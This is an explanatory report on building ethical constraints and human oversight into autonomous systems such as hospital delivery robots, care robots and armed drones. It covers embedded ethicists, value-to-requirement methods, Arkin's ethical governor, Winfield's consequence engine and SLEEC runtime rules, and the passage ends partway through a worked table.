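# Embedded ethics and human-in-the-loop oversight in the design of autonomous systems

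## What do embedded ethics and human-in-the-loop oversight mean?

Embedded ethics and human-in-the-loop oversight are two ways of keeping autonomous systems within acceptable bounds. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one, such as a self-driving car, a care robot or a software agent that books flights. Embedded ethics means building ethical analysis into the system's development, or ethical constraints into the system itself. An ethical constraint is a limit on the system's actions meant to protect people's safety, rights or interests. Human oversight works through oversight points, where a person can approve, change, stop or review what the system does. Strictly speaking, a human is "in the loop" only if the system may not act until that person approves, but many writers use the phrase for any human involvement.

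Some autonomous systems are only software, while others are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical things. *Human-Machine Collaboration and Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pfister, 2025) gives autonomous cars and search-and-rescue drones as examples. The problem of time is easy to see in these systems because the machine can keep moving while a person thinks.

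### A delivery robot and its cycle

Many hospitals use wheeled robots to carry specimens, medication, linen and meals. One such robot ran in a pilot at the St. Franziskus Hospital in Münster, Germany, in 2023. According to Fraunhofer IML's *A Game-Changer for Hospital Logistics*, a single box on the robot held a data link and the sensors and computing hardware for navigation, and the aim was for the robot to avoid obstacles and deal with people by itself.

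A robot like this works in a cycle that repeats as new data arrives. Its sensors detect shapes in the corridor ahead, and its data link might indicate that a lift is busy. Software turns these signals into a situation assessment, a model of where the robot is and what is around it. A program then compares the possible next moves (go on, slow down, wait, take the other corridor) and picks one, and the motors carry it out. Engineers often describe this cycle as monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with a store of knowledge that all four steps share.

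Here, to "decide" means to produce an output by calculation. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on robotic weapons, notes that some experts define robots as machines that sense, think and act, and adds that "think" means only processing if-then commands. Many current systems use trained neural networks for part of this work, but they still calculate their output.

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, follow the US Defense Science Board in calling a system automated if it runs on prescriptive rules that allow no deviation, and autonomous if it can devise different courses of action and choose among them. Hospital transport has both kinds. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, contrast guided vehicles, which may keep to a prescribed network of routes, with mobile robots, which can change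 their path around an obstacle. Even the mobile robots depend on staff, who may have to load them, confirm receipt, resolve access problems and recover failed missions.

Constraints and people can enter the cycle at every stage:

| Stage | Where a constraint can sit | Where a person can step in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trip | A list of goods that the robot may not carry | Staff set speed limits and no-go areas |
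| Sense and assess | Categories for the facts that matter, such as "person on the floor" | An operator corrects a wrong identification |
| Decide | A filter that removes forbidden moves before the program compares the rest | A nurse approves or refuses the selected move |
| Act | A separate limiter that cuts speed near people | An operator presses stop or takes over the steering |
| After the trip | An automatic search of the log for broken limits | A manager reads the log and changes the settings |

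Simeon Simoff, a professor of information technology who wrote about such systems for the magazine *Information Age*, places the ethical additions in both the situation assessment and the decision functions. The assessment is easy to forget. Suppose a hospital wants the robot to call a nurse whenever it meets someone who has fallen. The rule has no effect if the software classifies a patient on the floor as an obstacle and steers around them.

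A constraint can also be placed outside the machine. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) describes smart highways on which the road infrastructure controls the vehicles, so the vehicles have no moral decisions to make. On a smaller scale, signs on the service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut give the robot priority, so its software does not have to decide who goes first.

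### Three uses of "embedded ethics"

Writers use "embedded ethics" for three different activities, which McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) distinguish in *Embedded ethics*: bringing philosophers into computer science courses, programming ethical principles into algorithms, and having ethicists work with developers throughout a project.

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme is the best-known example of the courses. According to *Embedded EthiCS* (2018), an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy joins the professor who runs a computing course. Together they find a topic in the course that raises an ethical issue, develop case studies for one or two class sessions and design an assignment. Students practise noticing ethical problems in computing, reasoning about them with concepts from moral philosophy, and explaining their reasoning to others. *AI Governance in Higher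 Education* (2025) reports that Stanford also spreads ethics modules across its computer science curriculum, but argues that teaching so closely tied to particular contexts lacks an overarching framework to guide decisions across contexts. Because applying ethical principles to real cases takes intensive study, McLennan and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect that changes in teaching will prepare every developer to do it.

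They propose putting an ethicist on the development team from the start. For the delivery robot, that ethicist might ask at the planning stage whether the cameras need to record patients' faces.

Bonnemains and colleagues use "embedded ethics" to mean ethical reasoning built into the machine itself. They write formal models of ethical principles, which a program uses to judge each possible decision and explain why it is acceptable or not. They suggest this could be needed in, for example, a home-care robot that has to balance its user's privacy against their nursing needs.

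This report is about placing ethicists in development teams and building ethical rules into machines. Ethics courses may help with both, but their direct effect is on the engineers who take them.

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum makes nearly the same distinction, between ethics in design and ethics by design. Ethics in design covers the methods people use to analyse and evaluate a system's ethical effects while they develop it, such as the ethicist's question about cameras. Ethics by design is the technical work of building ethical reasoning into the system's algorithms, as in software that compares a patient's privacy with the need for a clear picture before it stores an image. Dignum and colleagues also include tools that guarantee that a system stays within given moral bounds, so a program that simply blurs every face would qualify even though it does no ethical reasoning. A third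 term, ethics for design, covers the codes of conduct, standards and certification that bind developers and users.

Writers do not use these labels consistently. Simoff, summarising Dignum's scheme, uses "embedded ethics" as another name for ethics in design, while Bonnemains and colleagues use it for what Dignum calls ethics by design. Readers of a technical paper or a company policy therefore have to check whether the phrase refers to people or to code.

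Dignum and colleagues expect a machine to do ethical reasoning only in special circumstances, when it has had to go outside limits that people set beforehand as ethical or when two ethical principles conflict. On that view, good limits are enough for a delivery robot on an ordinary trip. They also hold that the people who designed, deployed or used the machine remain accountable, however much reasoning it does.

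### In, on and out of the loop

Human Rights Watch sorts robotic weapons by the part people play in an attack. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop does both without any human input. The same terms apply to other machines. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts, one with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without anyone able to intervene in time.

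Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what the person's contribution causes. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the human can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If a nurse has to confirm before a robot's medicine drawer opens, the drawer stays shut while the nurse is away. But a robot that gives an operator ten seconds to veto a new route will take the route if the operator is away. Scales that rank machines by their degree of automation put these two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly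 more automated than the first.

The terms apply to individual decisions, and one machine makes many. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, reroutes around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routing, and has no part in the braking as it happens. If the driver can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, Baum and Laux count that as a third, "anticipatory" way of being on the loop. This gives the driver real control, but the driver still cannot intervene if the settings are wrong for a particular pedestrian, so this report treats the driver as out of the loop during the braking itself.

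A person can also be in or on the loop without providing real oversight. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. Similarly, Baum and Laux say that someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement is in the loop but not overseeing anything. An attentive person who can stop the system may protect people better than an inattentive one who must approve its decisions.

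"Human in the loop" has a further meaning in machine learning, which causes a lot of confusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to three origins: aviation, where the person has to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses become material for further training. In the machine-learning sense, the human in the loop may be an annotator who labels the examples a model is least certain about. For the delivery robot, this could be someone in an office marking camera images as "wheelchair" or "drip stand". That work may well make the robot safer in future, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the robot while it is operating, so it does not count as human in the loop in the sense used here.

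Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to release the human from the loop step by step as confidence in the system grows. Another, in defence surveillance, pointed to a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes. These interviews are better evidence of what practitioners want and expect than of how well either arrangement works.

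### Why designers combine rules and people

A programmed rule can act faster than a human operator. In Siwek and Świetlicka's simulations, the robots drive at 0.9 metres a second. If an operator needs ten seconds to read an alert and respond, the robot travels nine metres in that time, and the response comes too late to protect a child who steps out of a doorway. Pfister gives this difference in speed as one reason engineers still find it hard to include people in the feedback loops of cyber-physical systems.

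Rules can fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Bonnemains and colleagues discuss two traffic norms: a car on a highway must drive at 80 kilometres an hour or more, and a car on black ice must not exceed 30. On an icy highway, no speed satisfies both. A programmer can resolve the conflict by ranking the norms, but only if the programmer anticipated it. Logics that allow exceptions have the same limitation, because somebody has to model each exception. Mitchell and colleagues add that software agents are built to be flexible, so developers cannot list every sequence of actions and every failure before release.

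People can deal with cases that nobody anticipated, but only under certain conditions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, states that human judgement is essential in unforeseen situations, but that it helps only if the operator has enough time to react and an interface that supports quick intervention. The operator also has to know that there is a problem. A system may register high uncertainty and still continue because it has no mechanism for handing the decision to a person. People also make mistakes, including those caused by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

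Human attention is also scarce. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 recorded transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation with assumed service times. They tested a dispatch rule that forecasts how much staff time each robot mission will need and tries to keep deliveries punctual. Under that rule, 46% of robot missions started when none of the hospital's transport workers was idle, compared with 18% when the dispatcher picked robot missions at random. A further rule, which sends a robot only if idle workers can serve it, halved the calls to staff. It also made deliveries slightly more punctual, mostly because fewer robots went out. The calls in this simulation are for loading, receiving and cleaning, not for ethical judgements. But a request for approval would probably reach the same busy people, so the result suggests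 that a simple rule about when a machine may interrupt someone can be useful.

The EDPS warns against assuming that the obvious division of labour, with rules for routine and urgent cases and people for unusual ones, works by itself. It cites legal scholars who call this assumption the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". A badly designed combination can be worse than either the person or the machine alone, because the machine has to wait for the person and the person has too little time to think. In a hospital, for example, a robot might block a corridor while it waits for approval from a nurse, who eventually presses yes without reading the message.

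The designer therefore has to settle whether a rule or a person should make each decision, and what happens when neither suffices. The choice depends partly on risk and partly on how much time there is to act. In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to the risk that a system poses to individuals and society. The delivery robot needs a rule for braking when it meets a pedestrian, because no person could act soon enough. But it can wait for a nurse before releasing a controlled drug, and the harm from a wrong release justifies the wait.

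For the remaining cases, where no rule fits and no person responds, the designer needs a fallback state, which the system enters when it cannot continue safely. A delivery robot would normally stop at the side of the corridor and send an alert. But it may then be blocking a fire door or delaying a blood sample; in Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, a specimen has an assumed deadline of 25 minutes. Somebody has to work out beforehand where the robot may stop, whom it alerts and who fetches the sample.

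## How does a design team turn values into requirements?

If developers wait until a delivery robot is finished to ask whether it may film patients, they will already have settled much of the answer through their choice of cameras and software. McLennan and colleagues want an ethicist on the development team to raise such questions earlier. Other researchers have written procedures for turning a value such as privacy into a requirement that engineers can test. A team can use both an ethicist and such a procedure, and the ethicist is an obvious person to run it.

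### An ethicist on the team

The group, based at the Technical University of Munich, proposed the approach in 2020 and expanded it in 2022 into nine points of guidance for medical AI. Where money is short, an outside ethicist can join the team's meetings regularly. Before work starts, the team writes down how often and where it will meet with the ethicist, and who will attend. McLennan and colleagues think calling an ethicist only when developers notice a problem is not enough, because developers may miss problems. Their model is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended lab meetings, helped to draft research protocols and co-wrote papers.

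The ethicist also has to state which ethical theory an analysis rests on and why it suits the project, because the theory can change the advice. Suppose the developers of the delivery robot want to keep its video to study near-collisions. An ethicist who judges by overall consequences might agree if the recordings prevent enough injuries. One who starts from patients' right to control information about themselves might refuse unless the patients consent. Developers who know the theory can at least see which premise to dispute.

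The team agrees in advance who will make the final decisions. It can leave them with the lead developer, as in hospital ethics consultation, where the ethicist advises and the clinician remains responsible, or it can share them more evenly. In either case, McLennan and colleagues want a procedure for disagreements between ethicists and developers. They also want the team to report the issues it found, its reasoning and anything it left unresolved, as far as trade secrets allow.

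*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven projects that the Munich researchers have run since 2019. Only one develops robots. The others concern skin disease, genetic risk scores, medical imaging, brain technology and software that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals, so most of the experience comes from systems that do not move around among people.

The researchers drew nine tools from these projects, most of them ordinary social science methods. They map who has a stake in the project, review the literature, observe the developers at work and interview them. They hold focus groups with possible users and interview outsiders the technology may affect. They also check data for bias, run workshops and write papers with the engineers.

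Some of these tools produced specific findings. The embedded researchers who observed neuroscientists and their patients noticed that brain implant trials lacked clear plans for the implants after the trial ended. In a project on chest X-rays, a bias check showed that the software's performance gap between men and women was wider among older patients, and that it performed worst for older women. A developer who looked at sex and age separately could have missed this.

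### The care robot GARMI

The one robotics project concerned GARMI, a humanoid robot for telemedicine, rehabilitation and other help for older people. In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe more than four years of work alongside its engineers. The ethicists, social scientists and lawyers joined two years after the engineers started in 2018, so even this pilot did not follow the advice to involve them from the beginning. But the engineers were still building their first prototype when they joined and could change it.

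The team disagreed early on about how to consult nurses. The engineers showed care workers videos, told them there was nothing to fear and had them operate a robot arm. Breuer and colleagues objected that sessions like these get people to accept a robot but teach the engineers little about nursing. They arranged a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built Lego models and discussed which values should govern a care robot. Later they ran focus groups. Members of the public kept drifting from the prepared scenarios to superintelligence and the replacement of nurses, while healthcare workers gave answers more useful for the design.

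The clearest change to the robot came after the team's lawyers pressed the question of who would be accountable if GARMI hurt someone. The team realised that investigators would have to reconstruct the incident from stored data, so the engineers proposed a data recorder. After the focus groups, the team decided that nurses and older users should also be able to understand the recording, and added a tool that displays it visually. Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, derived four technical requirements for the recorder and implemented them in GARMI. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Robotics in nursing care*, the recorder logs all interactions with the robot and shows them in virtual, anonymised form.

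The design change is documented, but it is hard to say how much of it the embedded team caused. Skerlj and colleagues also wanted the recorder to meet EU rules on medical devices and data protection, so a good legal department might have asked for one anyway. The focus groups probably had more influence on the display for non-experts. Breuer and colleagues do not report that the engineers dropped a planned function or changed how the robot moves for ethical reasons.

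### From a value to a testable requirement

The GARMI team worked out how to turn accountability into a requirement for a recorder as it went along. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues began to develop in the late 1980s, gives designers a more systematic method. In *Digital ethics by design*, Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel (2025) teach a closely related method called Design for Values. A design team using this method studies the setting in which the technology will operate, identifies the relevant values, translates them into design requirements and builds a prototype. The team may return to an earlier phase because of what it learns from the prototype.

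A design team first turns values into principles, or norms, and then turns those into requirements. Sattlegger and colleagues define a value as an abstract expression of what is good and desirable, such as privacy or justice. A norm makes a value more specific by stating an obligation, such as "do not discriminate". A requirement states what the system must do to satisfy the norm. Pfister cites earlier research in which engineers who started from values could record why a requirement existed as well as what it specified. The record helps when someone later wants to delete a requirement that seems pointless.

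In 2021, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard procedure for turning values into requirements. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) presents it as a step-by-step method that combines innovation management, risk management and software engineering. The team describes the planned system and the people it will affect. To find the values at stake, the team considers the system's benefits and harms, its effects on people's character, and the duties it affects. The team then ranks the values, writes "ethical value requirements" for them and turns these into system requirements.

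For the delivery robot, one such chain might look like this:

| Step | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Value | Patients' privacy |
| Norm | The hospital uses corridor images only to steer the robot and keeps them no longer than steering requires |
| First requirement | The robot stores no camera images after delivery |
| Test | Testers run 200 trips and then search the robot's memory for images |

The test would soon expose a gap in the first requirement. If nobody is there to receive the parcel, the delivery never happens and the robot may keep its images indefinitely. A better version requires the robot to delete all images within 60 seconds of the end of a trip, whether or not the delivery succeeded, and forbids it to send copies to other computers. The testers then have to include failed deliveries and power cuts in their trials, and search for images in the network records as well as the robot's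 memory.

If the robot knocks over a patient, the images that could explain the accident may be gone a minute after the trip ends. Privacy and accountability conflict here, and the GARMI recorder suggests a compromise. The delivery robot could keep the images from the 30 seconds before a collision or an emergency stop, replace the people in them with anonymous figures, and delete the recording after a month unless an investigator needs it. The team would have to write this exception into the requirement and test it like the rest.

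A robot that passes every test might still fail to protect privacy. An operator could watch the live video, or a label on the parcel could show a patient's name. The norm therefore needs several requirements, and someone has to check whether they are enough together. Engineers can turn some norms into machine-readable rules that a system checks during operation, but the deletion requirement needs only ordinary software and a good test.

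Values also conflict in a patient's home. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* describes a robot designed with dignity, privacy and the user's control over it in mind. Image sensing could help detect a fall or record bathroom use, which may matter for survival, but it can also violate the person's dignity. The robot's designers put such dilemmas to caregivers and medical staff to find out whether the two groups judged them differently. A procedure can make a team ask these questions, but the team still has to decide whose answers should count.

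A design team can build in a moral theory from the start. In the thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) argues that standard value sensitive design lacks specific normative content. Care-centred value sensitive design fills this gap with care ethics, which judges a technology largely by its effect on relationships between carers and patients. However, Landuyt finds that this variant is still theoretical and lacks the practical tools robot designers need.

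### Is there evidence that it works?

Almost all the evidence comes from people who practise or teach these methods. Breuer and colleagues, like Willem and colleagues, report on their own projects. They say the engineers who joined their focus-group research became more open to other people's concerns, and they call this "tentative evidence". They also acknowledge a common complaint that researchers doing this kind of work say little about clear effects on the technology. The project's funder, the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), listed experimental testing of the tools among its aims. It meant testing them through joint design work and use in workplaces, not through comparison with a team that had no ethicist.

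Sattlegger and colleagues came closer to an evaluation by running a Design for Values course twice at a Dutch government IT organisation between March 2022 and March 2024. Each course consisted of six four-hour sessions over three months. Participants worked on two hypothetical systems, one that schedules electric car charging and one that tells citizens which benefits they may qualify for. The researchers concluded that the course helped foster the character traits needed for responsible design and improved accountability, but that its success depended on the wider organisation. They had designed and taught the course themselves. Because the systems were hypothetical, the study covers what professionals learned, not whether their products became safer or fairer. The researchers note that few studies examine how such interventions affect real systems.

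Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, list measuring a system's "ethicality" as an open challenge for their own method. The Munich group's 2020 proposal left open how to judge whether an embedded ethicist has done a good job. Counting design changes would be a start, but a team could make many trivial changes, and a good ethicist might confirm that the original plan was fine.

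Researchers could test these methods more rigorously by giving the same robot brief to several teams, assigning an ethicist to half of them at random, and asking outside reviewers to compare the requirements without knowing which team wrote them. They could then follow the robots in use and count complaints and injuries. None of these studies did this. The support for the methods is therefore plausible reasoning and some good examples, which may be enough to justify an inexpensive trial but not to treat an ethicist's presence as proof that a product is safe.

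### Ethics washing, power and cost

Critics worry about ethics washing, in which a company uses ethics work to look responsible or to head off regulation without changing its products. McLennan and colleagues share this concern. They want to keep ethical work separate from efforts to make a product more acceptable or marketable, and they expect that regulation, certification or other enforcement will sometimes be necessary. Tigard (2025), in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, presents the approach to companies as a competitive advantage that makes products more likely to be adopted. Tigard also co-wrote the 2022 proposal, and the two positions are in tension, because an ethicist whom a company hires to increase adoption will find it harder to advise against releasing the product.

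Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, warn that a company pursuing profit may ignore its ethicists. Interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at US technology companies, reported in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), support this concern. These employees had little formal authority over products and made more progress when they presented ethics as preparation for regulation or as quality control.

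The Munich researchers do not ask for a veto, and they reject the role of governing development because they think it would prevent open discussion. Tigard recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you". This approach worked reasonably well with GARMI, but the embedded team there had funding independent of the engineers. An ethicist on a company's payroll may need stronger protection. The agreed procedure for disagreements could, for instance, oblige the lead developer to answer an objection in writing before release, which would make the objection harder to ignore without giving the ethicist the power to block the release.

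Bleher and Braun also see a danger in giving ethicists influence. If advice depends on one person's judgement, two ethicists may treat similar cases differently, and either could steer the team towards their own view. Stating the ethical theory behind the advice makes such differences visible but does not show which theory is right. A written record of how each value led to a requirement helps more, because colleagues and outsiders can challenge each step. Working closely with developers may also narrow an ethicist's view. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, written by ethicists embedded in a cancer project, warns that more fundamental questions may go undiscussed. For example, an ethicist who spends months on how a hospital's delivery robot stores images may never ask whether the hospital should hire more porters instead.

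The last objection is that embedded ethics takes time and money. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post throughout a project, but admit that many projects cannot afford it, especially in poorer countries. The doctoral researchers on the GARMI project found that joint work added to the demands of their own disciplines. Tigard replies that embedded ethics need not drastically slow development and can prevent redesigns and user backlash, but gives no figures for either claim. For teams with less money, Willem and colleagues suggest embedding an ethicist only in selected phases. A small robot maker might choose the planning stage and the first hospital trial, when changing a camera or a storage rule is still fairly cheap.

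## How can a machine check its actions against ethical rules?

A design team can build some requirements into a machine before it leaves the workshop, such as deleting corridor images after each trip. Others depend on what the machine encounters at work. For example, whether a delivery robot may push a door open depends on who is standing behind the door. For these, engineers use runtime enforcement, which is software that checks the system while it operates and changes its behaviour when it would break a rule.

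### A governor for armed drones

The first full design came from military robotics. In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built an "ethical governor" for a simulated armed drone. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within set bounds. Arkin's governor sits between the controller, which proposes actions, and the actuators that carry them out, so every proposed attack has to pass through it. It then works through a fixed sequence:

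1. It turns sensor and map data into statements such as "target identified" or "target near a cultural landmark".
2. It tests the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. Each is a logical formula, and if any of them comes out true, the governor blocks the attack.
3. If no prohibition applies, it tests the obligations. Unless at least one order requires the attack, the governor blocks it.
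4. If an order does require it, the governor looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm low enough for the target's military importance. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

Blocking means replacing the attack with no action. The drone continues its mission, and the governor reports the constraint that stopped the attack to the planning software and the operator.

For the tests, Arkin's team set the controller to attack every enemy it identified. When the controller proposed bombing soldiers gathered in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed the attack. An attack that passes the check is within the limits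 that people encoded, which may allow bystanders to die.

The third step is unusual because it requires more than permission. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue that a machine should use lethal force only when a specific order requires it. The operator must read and accept each of these orders separately before the mission, which makes it clearer who is responsible. Requiring an order for every turn would be impractical for a delivery robot, but the same test might suit a drastic action such as unlocking a drawer of controlled drugs.

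One person at the console can overrule the governor to stop a permitted attack immediately, but allowing a forbidden attack takes coded authorisation from two people. The system first shows the operator each constraint the attack would violate, and afterwards it reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override for forbidden attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing.

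The governor's override logic is dangerous if engineers implement it literally, because an override reverses the governor's current setting. Suppose an operator cancels a permitted attack, and a moment later the governor withdraws permission because a bus has driven up. The override, still in force, then turns "do not fire" into "fire". Separate signals for "stop" and "permit" would avoid this.

The design assumes that the machine recognises targets accurately. The perception software has to give each object a category and a degree of certainty, and the governor compares that certainty with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the software confidently labels a hospital as a barracks, the prohibition on attacking hospitals has no effect. Arkin's team called accurate recognition a major assumption and expected technology to satisfy it eventually.

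### Simulating the outcome first

Arkin's governor compares a proposed action with a list of constraints. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues built a robot that predicts the outcome of each possible next action. Its "consequence engine" simulates the robot and its surroundings once per action, scores the outcomes, and allows only the actions with the best results for the people involved.

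*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains the method with a person who is walking towards a hole. An outcome scores 0 if the person stays safe, 4 if they are in a collision and 10 if they fall in. The person will fall in if the robot continues to its destination, but will collide with the robot if it steps into their path. The robot normally avoids collisions, but here the engine selects the collision because it is less harmful to the person. When every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks whichever suits its own task.

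Winfield's team tried this with small wheeled robots, some of which played the people. With one "person" in danger, the robot diverted it from the hole every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so in roughly four runs out of ten it saved neither. The result depended on noise, on which "person" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both. (The physical robots ranked actions by a weighted sum of several factors, as some route planners do.)

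Trials like these can only sample the situations a robot might meet. Dennis and colleagues wanted a proof, so they rebuilt the engine in a form that a model checker could analyse. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every possible run of a system. This is only feasible if the number of situations is finite, so they replaced the physical arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50% chance of stepping towards the hole.

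In one study, a robot had to reach a destination while keeping two people from falling into a hole. A formal proof showed that the robot always reached its destination. No proof could show that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. A weaker property was proved instead: if the software registers that a person is in danger and that the robot has a safe path to them, that person does not fall in. Even with this property proved, a further calculation showed that the second person fell with a probability of about 72%, while the first never fell. The robot always began by moving to the same far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person.

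Dennis and colleagues also verified the engine separately from the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any, all or none of four bad outcomes: the person falls, the robot falls, the person collides or the robot collides. The model checker covered all 65,536 cases, with 16 possible combinations of outcomes for each action. The engine never selected an action that would let the person fall into the hole unless every other action would do so too. This proves that the engine applies the intended priorities to the predictions it receives. It doesn't prove that the predictions are correct, so the person could still fall if the simulator wrongly predicts that they will stop at the edge.

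The researchers acknowledge other limits of the engine. It evaluates only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless step that leads to a situation where every option is bad. It puts people strictly before the robot, so it cannot let a robot come slightly too close to someone even to avoid being destroyed. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, which Dennis and colleagues think is too simple for robots in the home, where a user's privacy may compete with the need to report a problem.

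### Rules with exceptions

In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms and make context part of the rule. Each rule gives the robot a default response to an event and a different response if a further condition holds. In the standard example, a user in a nursing home asks the robot to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. If the undressed user is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway.

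Lawyers, nurses and ethicists can read and write rules like this. A program needs a more exact meaning, because the everyday word "unless" doesn't cover every case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". This implies that she attends if she is not in Rome, but it doesn't specify what she does if she is there, since she might join remotely. A clause beginning with "in which case" specifies what she does in Rome.

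When a rule has several exceptions, Troquard and colleagues treat each one as an exception to the one before it. The curtain rule then becomes three statements about a user who has asked for open curtains:

- If the user is dressed, the robot opens them.
- If the user is undressed and not highly distressed, the robot keeps them closed and explains why.
- If the user is undressed and highly distressed, the robot opens them.

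In general, let C₀ be the trigger, C₁, C₂, … the exceptions in order, and O₀, O₁, O₂, … the matching responses. The robot must carry out response Oᵢ when the trigger and the first i exceptions hold but the next exception does not (C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁). If all the exceptions hold, the last response applies. An exception therefore counts only if all the earlier ones hold.

### SLEEC@run.time

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a system that uses this logic to control a robot while it works. The system was designed around a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. The robot leads exercise sessions, brings meals and receives heart rate, activity and glucose data from each patient's smartwatch.

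The team used Townsend's method to write the rules. They listed principles such as privacy, autonomy and the avoidance of harm, and compared them with what the robot can do. Where a capability was relevant to a principle, they wrote a base rule, then asked where it would go wrong and added exceptions until no new concerns came up. For example, the robot starts a session by greeting the patient, but it closes the door first if the patient cares about privacy. Exercising behind a closed door in a hot room could be dangerous, so a further exception makes the robot ask whether it may leave the door open.

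The team revised the resulting nine rules during interviews with four experts. One expert proposed a new rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The experts disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data when the patient has not consented. Two thought this protects the patient's autonomy, while another thought it merely follows the law.

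The enforcement software forms a second monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop around the robot's own control software:

- **Monitor.** A program collects sensor data and turns them into yes-or-no conditions. A room at 26°C or above, for instance, becomes "too warm".
- **Analyse and plan.** The enforcer evaluates all the rules against these conditions and produces obligations, such as "alert the nurse". It uses a formal model of the rules that the team can also check for errors before use.
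- **Execute.** Another program translates each obligation into tasks. The robot's control software carries these out ahead of anything it had already planned.

Because the rules are separate from the control software, staff can load a new set while the robot is running.

De Sanctis and colleagues use an "ethics state space" to describe the purpose of the loop. The space covers only the ethically relevant features of a situation and has three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule is triggered. In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule is triggered, and the robot can return to the respectful region by fulfilling its obligations. In the ethics-disregarding region, the robot behaves unacceptably and cannot go back. It can end up there because it has no rules, because its rules do not cover the situation, or because it fails to do what they require.

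Routine events can put the robot in the critical region. For example, a patient who is ready for lunch triggers the rule about delivering meals, and the robot stays in the critical region until it has served the food. A more serious problem is that the enforcer cannot distinguish a situation in which all is well from one that nobody wrote a rule for, because neither triggers a rule. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of the respectful region assumes the rules are complete.

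### One rule, worked by hand

The team's main example is a rule for training sessions. Consider a patient who has stopped exercising after too few repetitions because of a painful knee, and whom the robot has not yet encouraged:

| Part of the rule | Condition | Response | True of this patient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If | The patient is not exercising | Show the next exercise after one minute | Yes |
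| First exception | The patient did too few repetitions | Encourage the patient | Yes |
| Second exception | The robot has already encouraged the patient | Ask on the screen how the patient wants to continue | No |
| Third exception | The patient has a physical problem from the exercises | Suspend the session and alert a nurse | Yes |

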